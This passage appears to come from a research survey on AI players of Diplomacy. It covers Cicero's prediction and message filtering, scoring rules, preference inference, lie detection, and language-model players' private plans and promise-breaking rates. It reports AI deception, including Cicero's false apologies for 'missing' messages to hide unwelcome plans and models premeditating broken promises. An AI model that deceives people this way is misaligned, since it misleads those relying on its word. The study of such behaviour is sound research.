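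Cicero then chose the orders with the highest expected value against these predictions, with a small bonus for orders that fitted its conversations. It set λ to 0.003 here, which made it much more willing to break its promises than it expected most opponents to be. If the anchor probabilities were 0.8 for keeping a promise and 0.2 for breaking it, Cicero would break the promise for a gain of just over 0.004, less than half a percentage point of the final score.

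### England's three replies

*Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* illustrates the method with a position in which Cicero, playing France, is fighting England, though both would benefit from stopping. Cicero proposes a truce that would let England concentrate on Russia while France turns to Italy. The researchers compare three possible replies.

In the first example, England agrees to take its fleet out of the English Channel if the French fleet returns to the North Atlantic. Cicero, playing France, predicts an 85% chance that England will withdraw to the North Sea. Cicero pulls back its own fleet as agreed and starts moving its armies away from the coast.

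In the second reply, England refuses because France has been fighting it all game and might betray it. Cicero now predicts about a 90% chance that England will attack. It sends its fleet against Edinburgh and keeps its armies on the coast.

In the third reply, the other player accepts the truce only if France also moves its armies out of Kiel and Holland. Cicero rejects this condition because it would leave France too exposed. It withdraws the fleet but keeps the armies where they can defend the coast.

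The board is the same each time, so only England's words can explain why Cicero expects a withdrawal in one case and an attack in another. The third reply, in which England demands that France leave Kiel and Holland, shows a different safeguard. The researchers describe the demand as England trying to take advantage of Cicero, but England might also make it out of an honest wish for more security. Cicero didn't need to know which it was, because leaving was a bad move for France either way.

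None of this shows that the predictions were right. The replies are alternatives at a single point in a game, so at most one could have led to real orders, and the researchers chose the example to show how the method works.

Cicero also used its predictions to decide what to say. In sensitive situations, it wrote eight candidate messages to a player, predicted how that player would respond to each, and discarded the three that left its planned orders with the lowest expected value. Experts compared accepted messages with discarded ones, and when they had a preference, they chose the accepted message 62% of the time.

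In *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who helped develop Cicero, recalls that it often stopped writing to a player once it had settled on a plan that the player would dislike. Its messages had to fit its plan, and the filters rejected every honest candidate as harmful to Cicero. A filter that discarded three messages in eight couldn't silence Cicero completely, so other filters probably contributed. On the next turn, Cicero would often apologise for not having seen the player's message in time. Zijlstra says players often accepted this as an understandable mistake and kept working with Cicero.

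The excuse was false, but filters that compare messages with planned orders can't catch a lie about when somebody read a message. Zijlstra's account is one developer's recollection and doesn't include a count of how often this happened, but it suggests that Cicero's silence could be a better clue to its plans than its messages.

### What the league results measure

Between 19 August and 13 October 2022, Cicero played 40 games in an online league against 82 people. The researchers didn't tell the opponents during play that one of the players was an AI. Players had five minutes to negotiate each turn. Cicero's average score was 25.8%, compared with 12.4% for its opponents. The seven scores in a game add up to 100%, so an equal share would be 14.3%, and Cicero's average determines its opponents' average. Cicero ranked in the top 10% of participants who had played more than one game, and second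 among the 19 who had played at least five.

The results show that Cicero was a strong player, but a program could win by choosing good moves while learning little from its opponents' messages. Meta had already used a similar planning method to build Diplodocus, a strong program for Diplomacy without messages. In one test, the researchers replaced Cicero's estimates of how good a position was with estimates learned only from human games, without changing its ability to read messages. Its average score in simulated games against six programs that only imitated people fell from 32.0% to 25.8%.

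Brown and colleagues used the league games to examine how talking affected Cicero's support orders. They compared its final orders with the orders it would have given at the start of each turn, before any messages. They counted supports between Cicero and another player for which the supported player made the move. The final orders produced 2.6 of these per game, compared with 2.1 for the starting orders. The human players averaged 3.5.

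Talking therefore seems to have helped Cicero coordinate, though less well than people did. But the increase mixes two effects, since Cicero may have learned what an ally already planned or persuaded the ally to do something new. The comparison also favours the final orders, because the allies chose their moves after discussing them with Cicero.

### Cicero against copies of itself

Wongkamjan and colleagues had Cicero play 180 games against itself to test how much its messages contributed to its results. In each game, three randomly chosen copies could send messages and the other four could not. The three used ordinary English in 60 games, could send only messages about game actions in another 60, and sent random messages from old games in the last 60.

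The researchers then estimated how the type of message and the choice of power affected the final number of supply centres. Messages about game actions, the best condition, added 0.2 centres compared with random messages (95% confidence interval −0.5 to 0.9). Playing France instead of Russia added 2.8 centres (2.0 to 3.6). They therefore argue that Cicero owes its success more to tactics than to communication.

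The comparison with France helps show how large the effect is, but it doesn't make the estimate for messages more precise. The average player has just under five centres, so the data are still consistent with meaningful messages increasing that number by nearly a fifth. With only three players sending messages, two-way conversations were also possible in just three of the 21 pairs.

A more serious objection is that games between copies of Cicero may understate the value of talking to people. The copies evaluate positions and plan in the same way, so each can use the board alone to predict much of what another will do. They also give less weight to promises that the sender would gain by breaking. People differ more from one another, and a friendly conversation may change what they do.

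Brown and colleagues' own simulations support part of this objection. In these simulations, one version of Cicero played against six identical opponents. The opponents were either full copies of Cicero or imitation agents, which choose orders and messages by copying human play, without planning.

| Version of Cicero | Score against six imitation agents | Score against six Ciceros |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 32.0% | 14.3% |
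| Sends about four times as many messages | 50.4% | 15.7% |
| Has no intents or message filters | 35.5% | 14.5% |
| Sends no messages and ignores those it receives | 10.8% | 10.5% |

Sending more messages raised Cicero's score greatly against imitation agents but hardly at all against copies of itself. The imitation agents had learned that people who exchange many friendly messages tend to treat each other well, so a talkative opponent could exploit them whatever it said. People are presumably harder to fool than the imitation agents but easier to influence than Cicero. If so, the value of talking with people falls between the two results.

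The last two rows help reconcile these simulations with the 180 games. Against copies of Cicero, messages written without a plan worked as well as ordinary ones, and Wongkamjan and colleagues found much the same for random messages. Dropping out of the conversation altogether lowered the result by nearly four percentage points. Because Wongkamjan and colleagues used random messages as their comparison, their finding is little evidence of how Cicero would do with no messages.

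Another version of Cicero sent no messages but still took account of those it received. Against imitation agents it scored 13.7%, compared with 10.8% for the version that ignored messages. This comparison comes closest to isolating what Cicero gained by using the messages it received, but each score has a margin of error of more than one point, so the difference could be chance. Imitation agents' intentions may also be easier to infer than people's, because the agents never plan a deception.

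Wongkamjan and colleagues proposed a better test, in which people would play against a Cicero limited to messages about moves, but they planned only five to ten games. Cicero had won 20 of its 24 earlier games against people, so a series that short could detect only a very large drop in its win rate.

### Predicting orders with and without messages

Cicero's scores depend on its tactics and its influence on people as well as its understanding of opponents, so they can't show how well it understood them. A direct measure would be the *dialogue gain*, which is how much better a player's orders can be predicted from the messages and the board position than from the board position alone. Neither *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* nor its supplement reports Cicero's dialogue gain or how often its predictions matched the orders people submitted.

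Brown and colleagues cite earlier work that indirectly supports the planning half of the method. In that work, piKL modelled strong human players better than imitation alone in chess, Go, Hanabi and Diplomacy. The Diplomacy games had no messages, so the result suggests that considering a player's interests helps to predict their moves, but it doesn't show how much their messages would add.

*From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds* (2026) describes an experiment in which language models other than Cicero predicted what the other players would do, given the messages that one player had sent or received that turn. One model, GPT-6-Sol, made more exactly correct predictions with the messages than without them, but it also improved when given the messages with their text blanked out. According to the paper, raw messages brought little improvement in this setup.

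The blank messages are a valuable control. If a model does better with them than with no messages, something other than the players' words must be helping, perhaps the record of who wrote to whom. That record also helped Jaidka and colleagues predict which player would finish ahead. Researchers who compared only real messages with no messages could mistake this help for an understanding of what the players said.

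The result doesn't settle how much Cicero learned from its conversations. Cicero's order-prediction model had trained on the webDiplomacy archive and could use messages from earlier turns, while the models in *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds* received only one turn's messages. Predicting the whole outcome of a turn exactly is also hard. In turns with a lot of interaction between players, three versions of one model did so less than 2% of the time, even with three earlier phases of the game as input. Messages could make one fleet's move much easier to predict and still barely change such a score.

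## What each player stands to gain or lose

Cicero's planning method assumed that every player wants a larger share of the final score. The rules give all seven players the same goal, to control 18 supply centres, so reporting that Germany wants to win doesn't distinguish it from the other players. What a player stands to gain or lose is more informative because it varies with position. Germany may have an unoccupied centre within reach of a French fleet, while England may depend on German support to hold Norway. A player down to one unit may need the others to agree to a draw before somebody takes its last centre.

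Researchers can work out stakes like these from the board and the scoring rule, then check an AI system's answer against them. Personal values are much harder to check. In *Whittling the Draw Size and the Win Only School*, the veteran player Edi Birsan recalls that when he could no longer win, he sometimes played to annoy a particular opponent and sometimes tried to get a unit to Edinburgh for fun, especially as Austria, Italy or Turkey. The log would show an Austrian army moving toward Scotland, but nothing in it would explain why.

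### How scoring sets the stakes

The rules only briefly cover games that nobody wins. In the older rulebook from Wizards of the Coast, all survivors share equally in an agreed draw. Renegade Game Studios' 2023 rulebook keeps this rule and adds turn and time limits. When a limit is reached, the player with the most centres wins. Tournaments and websites use many other scoring systems. According to *North American Face to Face Tournament Scoring Systems*, they all rate a win highest but differ in how they score games without a winner.

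Cicero's games used *sum-of-squares* scoring. A player who reaches 18 centres takes the whole score. Otherwise, a player with c centres receives

share = c² / (sum of the squares of all seven players' centres)

The table shows the shares in an invented position, before and after France takes one centre from Germany.

| Power | Centres before | Share before | Centres after | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
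| France | 10 | 42.0% | 11 | 49.6% |
| Germany | 8 | 26.9% | 7 | 20.1% |
| Turkey | 6 | 15.1% | 6 | 14.8% |
| Russia | 5 | 10.5% | 5 | 10.2% |
| England | 3 | 3.8% | 3 | 3.7% |
| Italy | 2 | 1.7% | 2 | 1.6% |
| Austria | 0 | 0% | 0 | 0% |

Squaring favours the large powers. Before the capture, France has 25% more centres than Germany but a 56% larger share of the score. The blog article *Supply Centre Scoring (SCS)* (2020) objects that the system exaggerates small gaps between powers, but approves of its definite result.

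Turkey's score falls slightly even though it keeps all its centres, because the capture raises the sum of the squares from 238 to 244 and Turkey's 36 is now a smaller share of it. When a power with *n* centres takes one from a power with *m*, the sum changes by 2(n − m + 1). Bystanders therefore lose if the attacker has at least as many centres as its victim, and gain if it has at least two fewer. Turkey has a small interest in Germany beating France, regardless of its opinion of Germany.

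Under other scoring rules, this capture would be worth nothing at the end of the game. If only an outright win counts, all seven players score zero with or without the capture. The blog article *Draw Size Scoring (DSS)* (2020) describes *draw-size* scoring, in which a winner takes all the points and the members of a draw split them equally. The six survivors would each get 16.7% either way. Earlier in the game, the capture would still matter under these rules, but only because it changes who is likely to win or survive.

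Scoring also affects how hard small powers should fight to stop a leader. Suppose one player has 17 centres, five have three each and one has two. In a draw, a player with three centres gets 14.3% under draw-size scoring but only 2.7% under sum-of-squares. If the leader takes one more centre and wins, the smaller player gets nothing under either system, and so has over five times as much to gain from stopping the leader under draw-size scoring. Calhamer, the game's inventor, warned in *Objectives Other Than Winning* (1974) that making draws less valuable could weaken the incentive to unite against a leader, while making them more valuable could encourage people to play for a draw from the start.

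Players notice these incentives. In *Moderate scoring systems*, a thread on webDiplomacy's forum, a player trying sum-of-squares for the first time writes that people with one or two centres have almost no reason to fight for survival, while strong players fight over centres that matter little for winning or securing a draw. A contributor to another thread, *Why Players Prefer Draw-Size Scoring*, also objects to the inequality that squaring creates. In the 17-centre position, the leader would get 85.5% without having won.

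Draw-size scoring gives players a different reason to attack small powers. If five of six survivors eliminate the sixth, each one's share of the draw rises from 16.7% to 20%. Players call this whittling the draw. For a position where the supply centers are split 15-10-3-3-2-1 and the other five powers have allied against the leader, Birsan advises the leader to tell the smallest powers that their large ally plans to eliminate them. The warning is believable because the ally would score more in a smaller draw.

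Birsan adds that many players who expect to be eliminated would rather see somebody win than see the others draw without them. An eliminated player scores zero either way, so the scoring rule can't explain this preference. An AI system that inferred stakes only from the score would conclude that such a player didn't care how the game ended.

### One player's stake in another's choice

The following measure is an illustration, not a standard statistic. Player A's stake in player B's choice between actions *b* and *b′* is

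S = (A's expected score if B chooses *b*) − (A's expected score if B chooses *b′*)

The expected score averages over everything else that might happen, including the other players' orders. If B has more than two options, a researcher can use the difference in A's expected score between the option that is best for A and the one that is worst.

Gains and losses are easiest to calculate on the last turn of a game with a fixed end date, because the centres each player owns at the end of that turn determine the score. Suppose the Scandinavian turn is Fall 1908, the last of the game, and the players begin it with the centres in the first two columns of the table above. Russia owns Sweden and has a fleet holding there. England supports the German fleet into Sweden, as promised. A French fleet in the Helgoland Bight attacks Denmark, which Germany owns but has left empty.

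| Power | Score if Germany goes to Sweden | Score if Germany goes to Denmark | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | 48.4% | 42.0% | +6.4 |
| Germany | 25.6% | 26.9% | −1.3 |
| Turkey | 14.4% | 15.1% | −0.7 |
| Russia | 6.4% | 10.5% | −4.1 |
| England | 3.6% | 3.8% | −0.2 |
| Italy | 1.6% | 1.7% | −0.1 |

France has the largest stake in Germany's choice, even if it doesn't know about Germany's bargain with England. Germany finishes with eight centres either way, because moving to Sweden gains that centre but loses Denmark. The move still lowers Germany's score because France grows. It also slightly reduces England's share, even though England talked Germany into it.

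Germany's best move also depends on what France does. If the French fleet stays away, going to Sweden gives Germany nine centres and 32.9% of the score, six points more than going to Denmark. If Germany cares only about its expected score, it should therefore go to Sweden unless it thinks a French attack is more than about 82% likely.

### What a value function can estimate

Earlier in the game, a researcher needs a *value function*, a program that estimates the players' final scores from the current position. Cicero's was a neural network that predicted all seven players' final scores from the board and recent orders, without using any messages. The supplement to *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* explains why the researchers didn't train it on human games alone. They had only about 100,000 final results, and one game's result is a very noisy guide to the value of a position in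 the middle of it, so they had Cicero play against itself while keeping its moves close to those of human players.

Cicero used this function to calculate something close to the stake measure. When deciding what to suggest to another player, it estimated its own expected score for each action that player might take, assuming Cicero kept to its planned orders. It considered only actions that the player was reasonably likely to choose and that a person might plausibly discuss at that point, and it suggested the one with the highest expected score for Cicero.

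Repeating the calculation for every pair of players would give an observer a full set of estimated stakes. But these estimates would not be the players' own views. A beginner may overlook a threat that came up thousands of times in the program's training. A private pact between France and Germany may also have changed England's prospects, and a program without access to messages can't account for it.

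Even a strong program has to assume something about how the other players will behave. In simulations against opponents who coordinated, Cicero's value function did better than one trained as if players chose their moves independently. It did worse among programs that didn't coordinate. The value of a position can therefore depend on how much cooperation one expects, and a player's expectations may differ from what the program assumes.

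Average scores also hide players' attitudes to risk. *A Myth Defended*, an article on Diplomacy strategy, compares one win and six losses with seven seven-way draws. Under draw-size scoring, both records total one win's worth of points, so a measure based on expected score treats them as equal. But a player who wants to avoid losing will choose the draws.

### The same orders from different preferences

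Suppose the German fleet goes to Denmark in Fall 1908. Germany may want the highest score and be 90% sure that France will attack. Or it may think an attack is only 10% likely but care more about stopping France than about its own score. Or it may have planned to go to Sweden and then miscounted the centres. The order is the same in all three cases, so to infer Germany's preferences from it, a researcher has to know what Germany believed and how well it reasoned.

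Inverse reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that infers what an agent wants from what it does, has the same problem. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe an agent by a *reward function* R, which represents what it wants, and a *planner* p, which turns those wants into behaviour. The planner includes the agent's skill, biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the resulting policy π, where

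p(R) = π

They prove that for any policy π and any reward function, some planner produces π from that reward function. The proof chooses a planner that produces π whatever the reward is. In Diplomacy, this would be a Germany that follows a fixed script and wants nothing. A second Germany could write the same orders because it wants to write exactly those orders for their own sake, and a third could write them because it wants the opposite and always picks the option it likes least.

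Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't rule out these absurd ones, because they are among the simplest. A realistic account of a person's goals and biases takes longer to write down than a script. Reversing both the goals and the planner in any realistic account also gives another account of about the same complexity. More games wouldn't help, since the proof already assumes that the observer knows the agent's whole policy. The observer has to add assumptions about how people reason or what they are likely to want.

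In a game, each player's best move also depends on what the others do. *Optimal Rates for Feasible Payoff Set Estimation in Games* (2026) considers two players in a *Nash equilibrium*, where neither can gain by changing strategy alone. Many sets of payoffs fit the same equilibrium. If every outcome is worth zero to both players, neither can gain by changing strategy, so zero payoffs fit any behaviour. The paper therefore aims to recover all the sets of payoffs that fit the behaviour instead of picking one. *Efficient Inverse Multiagent Learning* (2025) shows that a computer can find compatible payoffs in a reasonable time if the problem has a suitable form, but these may not be the players' actual payoffs.

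Researchers can narrow the possibilities by assuming more. *Suboptimality Loss for Inverse Learning from Imperfect Equilibria* (2026) assumes that players are near an equilibrium and that their utility is a weighted sum of known features:

U = θ₁φ₁ + θ₂φ₂ + …

The features φ describe the outcome, and the program estimates the weights θ. For Diplomacy, a researcher might list a player's own centres, France's centres and the survival of an ally. But if the researcher doesn't include "has a unit in Edinburgh", the method can't reveal that Birsan wanted one there.

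A player's mistakes can help an observer learn what the player wants, if the observer knows how often the player makes them. In *Inverse Game Theory for Stackelberg Games* (2022), Wu, Fang and colleagues study games in which one player commits to a strategy and the other responds. They find that the second player's preferences are easier to learn if that player is imperfectly rational in a known way. A perfectly rational player's choices show only which option is best. An imperfect player chooses a slightly worse option more often than a terrible one, so the frequency of each choice also shows how strongly the player prefers one option to another.

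If the rate of mistakes is unknown, some of this advantage disappears. In Cicero's formula, λ describes how closely a player follows human habits, and doubling both λ and the value of every outcome leaves the predicted moves unchanged. A player who cares a great deal but responds weakly to gains therefore looks the same as one who cares less but responds strongly. Armstrong and Mindermann regard such rescaling as harmless because it doesn't change which outcome a player prefers, but it does matter when comparing how much two players have to lose. Measuring every stake in shares of the final score sets a common scale, but assumes that players value those shares equally.

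Standard models of human error are also imperfect. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points to observable differences between human behaviour and data generated from the usual assumptions. Short-sightedness is one complication. In *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, Skalse and Abate (2024) study agents who discount the future in ways economists often attribute to people, such as giving extra weight to immediate rewards. They find that such an agent's behaviour alone generally doesn't reveal enough about its preferences to work out what it should do. If Germany betrays England for one centre, it may not value the alliance, or it may value it but find the centre too tempting.

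### When a log does reveal a preference

Occasionally a position forces a player to choose between outcomes that people value differently. Calhamer describes a postal game in which three survivors had 17, 11 and 6 centres. The second-place player could have secured second place by giving the leader a centre, which would have ended the game at 18-10-6. This player cared only about winning or drawing, and refused. The third-place player would have been happy with second, but any attack on the second-place player would have let the leader win. The two joined forces and got a three-way draw.

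Their orders would have made them look equally committed to the draw. A careful reader of the log could infer something about the second player, who turned down a guaranteed second place, but almost nothing about the third, who never had that option. To learn what players value, a researcher needs many positions like the second player's, which may be rare.

The messages offer more evidence, but players have reasons to misrepresent their preferences. In *Diplomacy and Game Theory*, Rosen ranks the usual outcomes from best to worst as a win, a small draw, a larger draw, survival, and elimination. Some players, called "carebears" by others, prefer a long alliance and a draw to a win. Since a carebear makes a safe ally, everyone has an incentive to look like one. Players also benefit from appearing to hold grudges, because it makes their threats to fight to the death more convincing. Rosen concludes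 that opponents usually won't believe a player who declares such preferences, even when the player is telling the truth.

### Bait, switch and edge

Wongkamjan and colleagues' lie detector from *Should I Trust You?* is the most direct attempt so far to use stakes to interpret Diplomacy messages. It calculates three numbers for each proposal, called bait, switch and edge, which are terms from scams. The table gives these numbers for England's proposal in the Fall 1908 example, assuming that Germany had planned to defend Denmark and that England might break its promise by holding in Norway.

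| Measure | Question | Result (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Bait | If England keeps its word, how much better is Sweden than Denmark for Germany? | 25.6 − 26.9 = −1.3 |
| Switch | If Germany goes to Sweden, how much does it lose if England withholds support? | 25.6 − 20.1 = 5.5 |
| Edge | If England withholds support, how much does it gain by sending Germany to Sweden? | 3.7 − 3.8 = −0.1 |

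The bait value shows whether the proposal would benefit its recipient. This one wouldn't benefit Germany, even if England is completely honest, because France would take Denmark. The switch value measures how much England's choice matters to Germany, and the edge value measures how much Germany's choice matters to England. A typical scam would score high on all three. Germany should turn down this offer, but England has nothing to gain by lying about it.

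The real program has to estimate these numbers. Peskov and colleagues' games don't record what players planned before negotiating, so the program uses Cicero's policy to guess what the recipient would otherwise have done. If Germany had planned to enter the North Sea, a bait value based on Denmark would use the wrong baseline.

Wongkamjan and colleagues trained the program on 344 messages with hand-annotated negotiations, including 59 lies, and another 1,500 whose proposals the parser had extracted. In the test on 1,000 messages, it flagged 20, of which 19 were among the 80 lies, a recall of 0.24. With so few flags, its true precision could plausibly be anywhere from about 75% to nearly 100%.

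For comparison, they asked Llama 3.1-8B, a small language model from Meta, to judge the same messages using the board and Cicero's predicted orders. It flagged nearly half of them. Its recall was 0.55, but its precision was 0.095, hardly better than the 0.08 expected from flagging messages at random. The network that Peskov and colleagues trained in 2020 had an F1 score of 0.21, compared with 0.38 for the new program.

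The comparison doesn't show how much the three values contributed, because the published results don't include a test of the same classifier on the text alone. The gain over the 2020 network could come partly from a better language model. On Meta's larger archive, the program flagged 1.4% of messages. If players there lied about as often as in Peskov and colleagues' games, the program probably missed most of those lies too.

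The program raised one false alarm. Germany told Russia that Austria had asked for help against Warsaw, and offered to stay out of Russia's way if Russia's Baltic fleet concentrated on defending Sweden from England. The program correctly calculated that Germany could make a short-term gain by betraying Russia, but Germany kept its promise.

### Negotiations with known preferences

Researchers can avoid much of the identification problem by assigning people their preferences. *CaSiNo* (2021) presents 1,030 conversations, averaging 11.6 messages each, in which two people play neighbours at a campsite and bargain over extra food, water and firewood. The researchers randomly ranked the three items as high, medium and low priority for each participant, as *Towards Emotion-Aware Agents For Negotiation Dialogues* (2021) explains. Participants then made up their own reasons for these priorities,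 such as needing water for a hike.

An AI system's guess about a participant's priorities in one of these conversations is either right or wrong. With six possible orders, random guessing would succeed one time in six. Diplomacy provides no correct answer to check such a guess against. The researchers also collected participants' personality traits and demographic details before the negotiation and subjective ratings of it afterwards, which a typical Diplomacy log lacks.

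But assigned priorities make it easier to infer what a negotiator wants than it would be in ordinary life. The system only has to work out how the person ranks food, water and firewood, because those goods are fixed in advance. Each conversation also involves just two people dividing a few goods, and no third party stands to gain or lose from the deal.

The STAC corpus, a collection of online games of Settlers of Catan, comes closer to Diplomacy. Several players compete to build roads and settlements, and negotiate trades of resources such as wood and clay in a chat window. Nobody assigned the players' preferences, but the game narrows them down, because a player who wants to build a road needs particular resources. Annotators marked what each message offered or requested. A trade takes place as soon as both players accept it, so neither can fail to deliver.

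A Diplomacy game log shows how a broken promise affected the other five players and whether its victim ever cooperated with the betrayer again. Diplomacy is therefore better for testing whether an AI system understands who will gain or lose from a choice, while the CaSiNo negotiation dataset is better for testing whether it can work out what someone values.

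## Private notes and stated plans of language-model players

Language-model players leave a fuller private record than people do. A general-purpose model keeps no memory between requests, so the software running the game has to store each player's private notes and include them in later requests. Researchers can read these notes afterwards.

Duffy and colleagues presented their software, which they call a harness, in August 2025. It works with off-the-shelf models with no special training in Diplomacy. Every's *How We Made AI Diplomacy Work*, the developers' account of the project, explains that they added the diary and ratings after asking what people think about while playing, such as whether another player is an ally or an enemy. Every also describes games in which seven different models competed, each sending up to five private or public messages per negotiation phase.

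### What the models write and when

| Point in the turn | What the model receives | What it writes |
|---|---|---|
| Negotiation round | Board, goals, ratings, recent diary entries, messages | Messages to one or more players, or to everyone |
| After the round | Board, diary summary, that round's messages, goals, ratings | A summary of the talks, its intent for the coming orders, new ratings, new goals |
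| Orders | Board, possible orders, past orders, goals, ratings, recent diary entries | Its reasoning, then its orders |
| After the results | What happened | Diary entries looking back on moves and talks |

The stated intent is the most useful of these for studying promises. Duffy and colleagues instruct each model to list the moves it has agreed to and state whether it intends to carry them out. In the Scandinavian turn, Germany's entry might read "I agreed to enter Sweden but will attack Norway." A researcher would need both a truthfulness label and a recorded plan to learn as much about a human playing Germany.

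Models write this entry between negotiation rounds, and the main experiments had three rounds per turn, so a log that keeps every version would show roughly when a plan changed. If Germany's entry after the first round already names Norway, and Germany promises Sweden in the second, the promise was probably a lie. But even the earliest entry comes after the first messages. The persuasion formula that Wongkamjan and colleagues used requires a plan made before any talk, so applying it here would mean asking the models for one at the start of the turn.

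The goals that models list are less informative than they look, because Duffy and colleagues tell every model to control 18 supply centres, expand aggressively and avoid passive holds. A model playing Germany that lists expansion as a goal may only be repeating these instructions, whereas a specific goal such as taking Sweden reflects its reading of the position.

### Six ratings among three powers

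Each of the seven players rates the other six on a scale from enemy (−2) to ally (2), which makes 42 ratings per update. A researcher can compare each rating with what the rated player wrote and the orders that player then gave.

The table below does this for three powers in an invented version of the Scandinavian turn. Germany has promised England that it will enter Sweden but has arranged with Russia to attack Norway instead.

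| Rater and rated player | Rating | What the rated player told the rater | What the rated player ordered |
|---|---|---|---|
| England on Germany | Ally (2) | It will enter Sweden | Attack on Norway |
| England on Russia | Enemy (−2) | It will hold in Sweden | Support for the attack on Norway |
| Germany on England | Enemy (−2) | It will support Germany into Sweden | Support for Germany into Sweden |
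| Germany on Russia | Friendly (1) | It will support the attack on Norway | Support for the attack on Norway |
| Russia on England | Unfriendly (−1) | It has no interest in Sweden | Support for Germany into Sweden |
| Russia on Germany | Friendly (1) | It will attack Norway | Attack on Norway |

With Russian support, the German fleet overpowers the English fleet and forces it out of Norway. England misjudged Germany, and the table shows what misled it. If Germany's stated plan also includes the attack, the researcher can rule out a mistyped order.

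Germany's rating of England is harder to interpret. England did exactly what it promised, yet Germany calls it an enemy, which may mean only that Germany is about to attack. The instructions list the five labels without defining them, so "enemy" can describe either a player the model fears or one it plans to attack. Duffy and colleagues found that nearly all models, as they gained supply centres, rated the other players as more hostile, while the others' ratings of them stayed more neutral. The leading players may have been choosing whom to attack next, or they may have expected the others to unite against them. A test that scored Germany's rating as a prediction about England would count it as wrong, even though Germany may not have misjudged England.

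Duffy and colleagues also checked how often two players gave each other the same rating. For Kimi-K2, Grok 4 and DeepSeek, the ratings matched 60–70% of the time. GPT-4o rated more than 40% of its relationships lower than the other player did, and Llama 4 Maverick rated about 40% of its relationships higher. Matching ratings are weak evidence of mutual understanding, because most ratings start at neutral and two declared enemies also give each other the same rating. In a separate test, Kimi-K2 broke its promises more often than any other model, despite its high rate of matches.

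### How often models keep their word

In Duffy and colleagues' main comparison, the tested model played France, and Devstral Small, a small open model, played all six opponents. Each tested model played 20 games, which ended by game year 1925. Scores combined years survived, final supply centres and a bonus for an early win. OpenAI's o3 scored highest, at 41.2, and Google's Gemma 3 12B scored lowest, at 29.4.

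Two copies of GPT-4o tracked promises in eight games for each of four models. One picked out France's promises, and the other judged from the next orders whether France had kept them. Gemini 2.5 Flash broke 35.2% of its promises on average, and Kimi-K2 broke 51.2%. The table shows what percentage of each type of promise was broken.

| Model | Neutrality | Defence or non-aggression | Joint attack | Support |
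|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10.4% | 18.9% | 59.8% | 65.8% |
| Qwen3 | 25.3% | 34.1% | 62.3% | 74.4% |
| Mistral Small | 23.2% | 28.7% | 78.1% | 76.0% |
| Kimi-K2 | 29.9% | 49.3% | 61.6% | 71.8% |

Kimi-K2 offered more joint attacks than the others, but this explains little of its high overall rate of broken promises. If it had made the same mix of promises as Gemini, it would still have broken about 48% of them.

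Duffy and colleagues suggest that models keep promises that require little sacrifice and break those that would most limit their freedom. But promises of support may also be harder to carry out than promises to stay neutral, which a model can keep by doing nothing. Each model receives a list of possible orders that includes support for its own units but not for other players' units, so it has to work out those orders itself. Between 6% and 14% of the models' orders were invalid, and the judge counts a failure to provide promised support as a broken promise.

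The stated intents could help separate betrayal from incompetence. If France wrote that it would support Italy and then submitted no valid support order, it probably made a mistake. The judge received only the promises and the orders, although it had to label each betrayal as strategic, opportunistic, chaotic or made under pressure. Duffy and colleagues tested its reliability by running GPT-4o at three settings on 50 messages. The results agreed 84% of the time (a kappa of 0.5, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect), which measures GPT-4o's consistency but not its accuracy.

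For *SPIN-Bench*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2025) had six models play the seven powers for up to 20 game years, and asked each to write a negotiation strategy along with its messages. A language model then judged whether each of 1,864 messages fitted its sender's strategy. The share that did ranged from 98.2% for DeepSeek-R1 to 100% for OpenAI's o1. These results at first seem to contradict the betrayal rates above.

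These figures don't measure honesty. If Germany's strategy is to reassure England and then attack Norway, a false promise to enter Sweden fits that strategy. A close match is also unsurprising because the model writes the strategy and the messages together. People who checked 5% of the messages agreed with 98.5% of the labels, but someone who marked every message as fitting would have agreed with the labels about as often. The paper's main text names Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the judge, while an appendix describes o1, one of the players, as the judge.

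Yao and colleagues also measured how often other players accepted each model's proposals. The rate ranged from 37% for GPT-4o to 67% for o1. In a related experiment, o1 ended with 17 supply centres without negotiation and 10 with it, but the researchers ran only one game of each kind. Their "perspective-taking" score counts messages that acknowledge the recipient's point of view, whether or not the sender has understood it correctly.

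Stronger models have since replaced those tested in both studies, so the studies' scores are poor evidence about current systems. CodeSOTA's *Diplomacy Arena*, a third-party table, includes some newer models and lists Gemini 3 Pro at 60%, o3 at 58% and Opus 4.5 at 57%. Those scores measure performance in the game, not whether a model's plans match its orders.

### Whether a written plan is an intention

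There is a good case for treating a stated intent as a real plan. The model writes it before the orders, so a researcher can compare the two. Opponents can't read it, so a false entry wouldn't fool them. The model may also depend on it: Duffy and colleagues warn each model that it won't see the full negotiation when it chooses orders, and must pass on anything important through its summary. The entry would then help produce the orders, much as Cicero's logged plan helped produce its messages. (The published template for the order step does have a space for that turn's messages, so anyone reusing the harness should check what the models actually received.)

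The best recent evidence on whether such plans predict actions comes from simpler games. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Lie*, tested GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 Maverick in six games for groups of five. In each of ten rounds, an agent privately wrote down its intended action and planned announcement, made a public announcement, heard the others' announcements and then acted. The study covers about 126,000 agent-rounds. Its *premeditation rate* is

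PR = (cases where action ≠ announcement and announcement ≠ plan) / (cases where action ≠ announcement)

In the Diner's Dilemma, five people split a bill equally, which tempts each of them to order the expensive meal. GPT-5.2 went against its announcement 96.7% of the time, and more than 96% of those breaks were already in its private plan. This suggests that the plans reflected what it intended to do, but a tally of its past choices would have predicted the next one almost as well, because it ordered the expensive meal in nearly every round.

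The result was very different in the Volunteer's Dilemma, in which everyone loses unless somebody makes a sacrifice. GPT-5.2 had planned to break only 4.5% of the announcements it broke in that game. It usually announced what it had planned, then did something else after hearing the other players. Its plans may have been sincere when it wrote them, but they were poor predictors of what it would do at the deadline.

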